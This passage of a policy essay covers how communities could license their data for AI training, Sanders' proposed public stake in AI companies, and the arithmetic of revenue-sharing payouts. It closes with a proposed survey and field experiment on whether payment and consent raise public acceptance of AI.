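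1. **Planning.** The company writes down in plain language what it wants, why, and what the community would get out of it. It identifies who is affected and who can legitimately speak for them, here elders, schools, libraries, linguists and local organizations. It chooses how much say to offer, from informing people to sharing decisions with them. Then it picks methods that suit the place, works through existing local groups, sets a timetable, and arranges for complaints and for reporting back.
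2. **Asking.** A trained facilitator runs workshops around six headings: why, what, who, how, when and where. The questions include which uses to forbid, who may see the data, and whether the community can revoke its permission. In the example, people put ceremonial songs and prayers off limits, keep the recordings in a local archive, and ask that any profits pay for language teaching.
3. **Writing it down.** Lawyers turn the answers into a contract, and the community reviews the draft. The sample clauses provide for a register of who used the data, audits, a review at least once a year, and notice of any breach, for example within 72 hours. Disputes go to community mediation, then binding arbitration, then a court of the community's choosing.
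4. **Enforcing it.** Possible tools include a local oversight committee, a certification label, and software that cuts off access after a breach.

Consulting contributors belongs to the same phase as planning. Verhulst and colleagues developed tools only for the work before enforcement, which they leave to future research. They also say that evidence on whether social licensing works is limited. A newer GovLab guide, described by The Living Library, also covers the first phase and includes a worksheet for recording "red lines".

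Under Verhulst and colleagues' contract clauses, either side can end the agreement, and the company must then delete or return the data and everything derived from it, including AI models. A start-up might agree to that for a translation tool, but a developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would probably leave the community's data out rather than risk having to delete the model. Some communities would be content to be left out, while others would find that chatbots handled their language badly.

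Verhulst and colleagues also designed the process for one community dealing with one data user. They suggest that a social license may be the wrong tool if groups with competing claims to the data can't agree. The cases they cite involve small or well-organized groups. In Britain, 15 community choirs voted on terms for AI training on their singing, and wanted credit for each choir more than for each singer. Karya, an Indian cooperative, pays people above-market wages to record and label data, and gives them a say in later uses. The process fits groups like these, or Te Hiku Media, much better than everyone who has posted on Reddit.

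### Public stakes in AI companies

Senator Sanders' bill would give the public half the stock of AI companies and a say in their decisions. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Fortune (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions they thought harmful. Sanders justifies this in his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, by pointing to the creative work of tens of millions of people that went into AI. But the bill would pay Americans equally as citizens, whether or not they contributed any of that work.

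The fund would need about $350 billion in cash every year to pay everyone the promised $1,000 or so. If the companies paid no dividends, it would have to sell shares. Selling 5% of its holdings each year would reduce the public's stake in the companies from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and the commissioners' votes would shrink with it.

Affected companies might challenge the law's constitutionality, according to Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The Center Square quotes critics who expect it to drive AI companies abroad. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead, and OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, which it might seed with donated shares, according to American Action Forum. These would be far smaller. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example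 of a $60 billion stake, or 2% of a $3 trillion company. A 5% payout on that stake would give each American about $9 a year.

### How far the money goes

The same trade-off applies to any revenue-sharing scheme. Each person's share is r × R / N, where r is the rate, R is the revenue and N is the number of recipients. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue pays out 1% of it, or $500 million.

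| Recipients | Number | Each receives per year |
|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 300,000 | $1,667 |
| Creators of all kinds | 3 million | $167 |
| All Americans | 330 million | $1.52 |
| Internet users worldwide | 5 billion | $0.10 |

The first sum would matter to many authors, but the last two would cost more to send than they are worth. A larger levy would help each author much more than each member of the public. If five companies of this size each paid 5%, the fund would have $12.5 billion, which is about $41,700 for each of the 300,000 authors but $38 for each American. To pay every American $1,000, the government would need $330 billion, more than the five companies' combined revenue.

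A legislature therefore has to choose between paying meaningful sums to a few people and token sums to everyone, unless it takes a stake in the companies on the scale of Sanders' half. A token payment may be worse than none if it makes people feel that someone has valued their contribution at $1.52. A fund could instead support libraries, as Open Future proposes. The United States has roughly 17,000 public library buildings, and $500 million would give each about $29,000 a year, enough for people to notice.

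### Objections and replies

Some critics fear that payment will keep contributors quiet about larger harms. A royalty of $1,667 carries less of this risk, provided it doesn't require a promise not to complain, because few authors would stop worrying about their jobs for that amount. Ownership is a bigger worry. Axios points out that even a small stake gives the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. Voters would have the same reason, and politicians in Alaska, which pays residents a dividend from its oil fund, have found such payments hard to reduce. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but he also wants a dividend that grows with the companies. He would presumably reply that commissioners with votes can do more about safety than regulators without them. That may be true if the commissioners aren't also accountable for the next year's dividend.

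Fixed licensing fees do protect the richest firms, as critics object. A $100 million archive license equals 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 200% for one that earns $50 million. A percentage charge largely avoids the problem. At 1%, the smaller company would owe $500,000, and an exemption below some level of sales would remove even that. Chan and colleagues would likewise focus on commercial developers. A levy does not address exclusive deals between large publishers and large developers, which are harder to fix. A charge on sales within a country, like the one Open Future proposes for the EU, would still apply to companies that moved their training abroad.

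Critics object that compulsory licenses pay people while removing their right to refuse. Defenders can reply that most contributors have no such right in practice. An American author can refuse only if the courts eventually decide that training isn't fair use, so a guaranteed fee could leave her better off. A British author would be giving up a right that the law already recognizes, even if she has trouble enforcing it. A government that wants acceptance should therefore expect a compulsory license to look like confiscation wherever owners now have a right to refuse.

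A compulsory license could leave some room for refusal by exempting unpublished work, material behind a paywall, and voices and faces. It could also expire after five years unless the legislature renews it, and contributors could elect some members of the board that sets the fee. Someone who objects to training altogether would still need an opt-out, which would bring back some of the uncertainty the license was meant to end. For published books and pictures, an opt-out that takes a minute and that developers must honor in their next model seems worth the added uncertainty, since few people use such rights.

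### A study that would settle more

The proposed test of premise 3, in which people read one of several accounts of how developers got their data, varies only payment and consent. A fuller version, called a factorial survey, would also vary whether contributors' elected representatives negotiated the terms or the developer set them alone. There would be eight accounts, and one group would still read nothing about data. Researchers would survey contributors and the general public separately, because their answers may differ.

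The survey would need about 4,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point increase in acceptance from payment, assuming that 40% of people accept AI development without it and that half of the respondents read about payment. Testing whether payment works better when contributors also have a say means comparing two differences, so detecting an effect of the same size would take four times as many people, or about 19,000. Most of the experiments on payment for data have had fewer than 1,500 participants.

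People who only read a description of a payment scheme have nothing at stake, so the next step would be to test one with real money. For example, a collecting society with 40,000 illustrators in 20 regional chapters could draw lots to choose 10 chapters to be paid first, with the other 10 paid 18 months later. Five of the first 10 chapters would also elect negotiators who could change the terms. Researchers would survey the same illustrators before the first payment and every few months afterward, and track actions such as opting out, renewing licenses or joining lawsuits.

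Suppose acceptance rose from 30% to 40% in the paid chapters and from 30% to 36% in those still waiting. The payments would account for about 4 points, and the other 6 would have happened anyway. The waiting chapters would know their money was coming, which might raise their acceptance early and hide part of the effect. With only 20 chapters, the study could miss a small effect, and it would provide even less evidence about the negotiators.

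The public is harder to study because news of the payments would reach every region at once. Researchers could randomly choose half of a country's local media markets and pay for months of plain factual notices about the scheme there. They would then survey the same residents in both halves for at least a year, asking about AI before mentioning data to avoid prompting them. A new model, a scandal or a round of layoffs would almost certainly occur in that time, so the surveys would also show whether any gain in acceptance lasted through such events.

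A developer could easily afford all this, but people would have good reason to doubt a favorable result from a study the developer ran itself. An independent team should run the study and publish the design before the first payment and the data afterwards, whatever the result.
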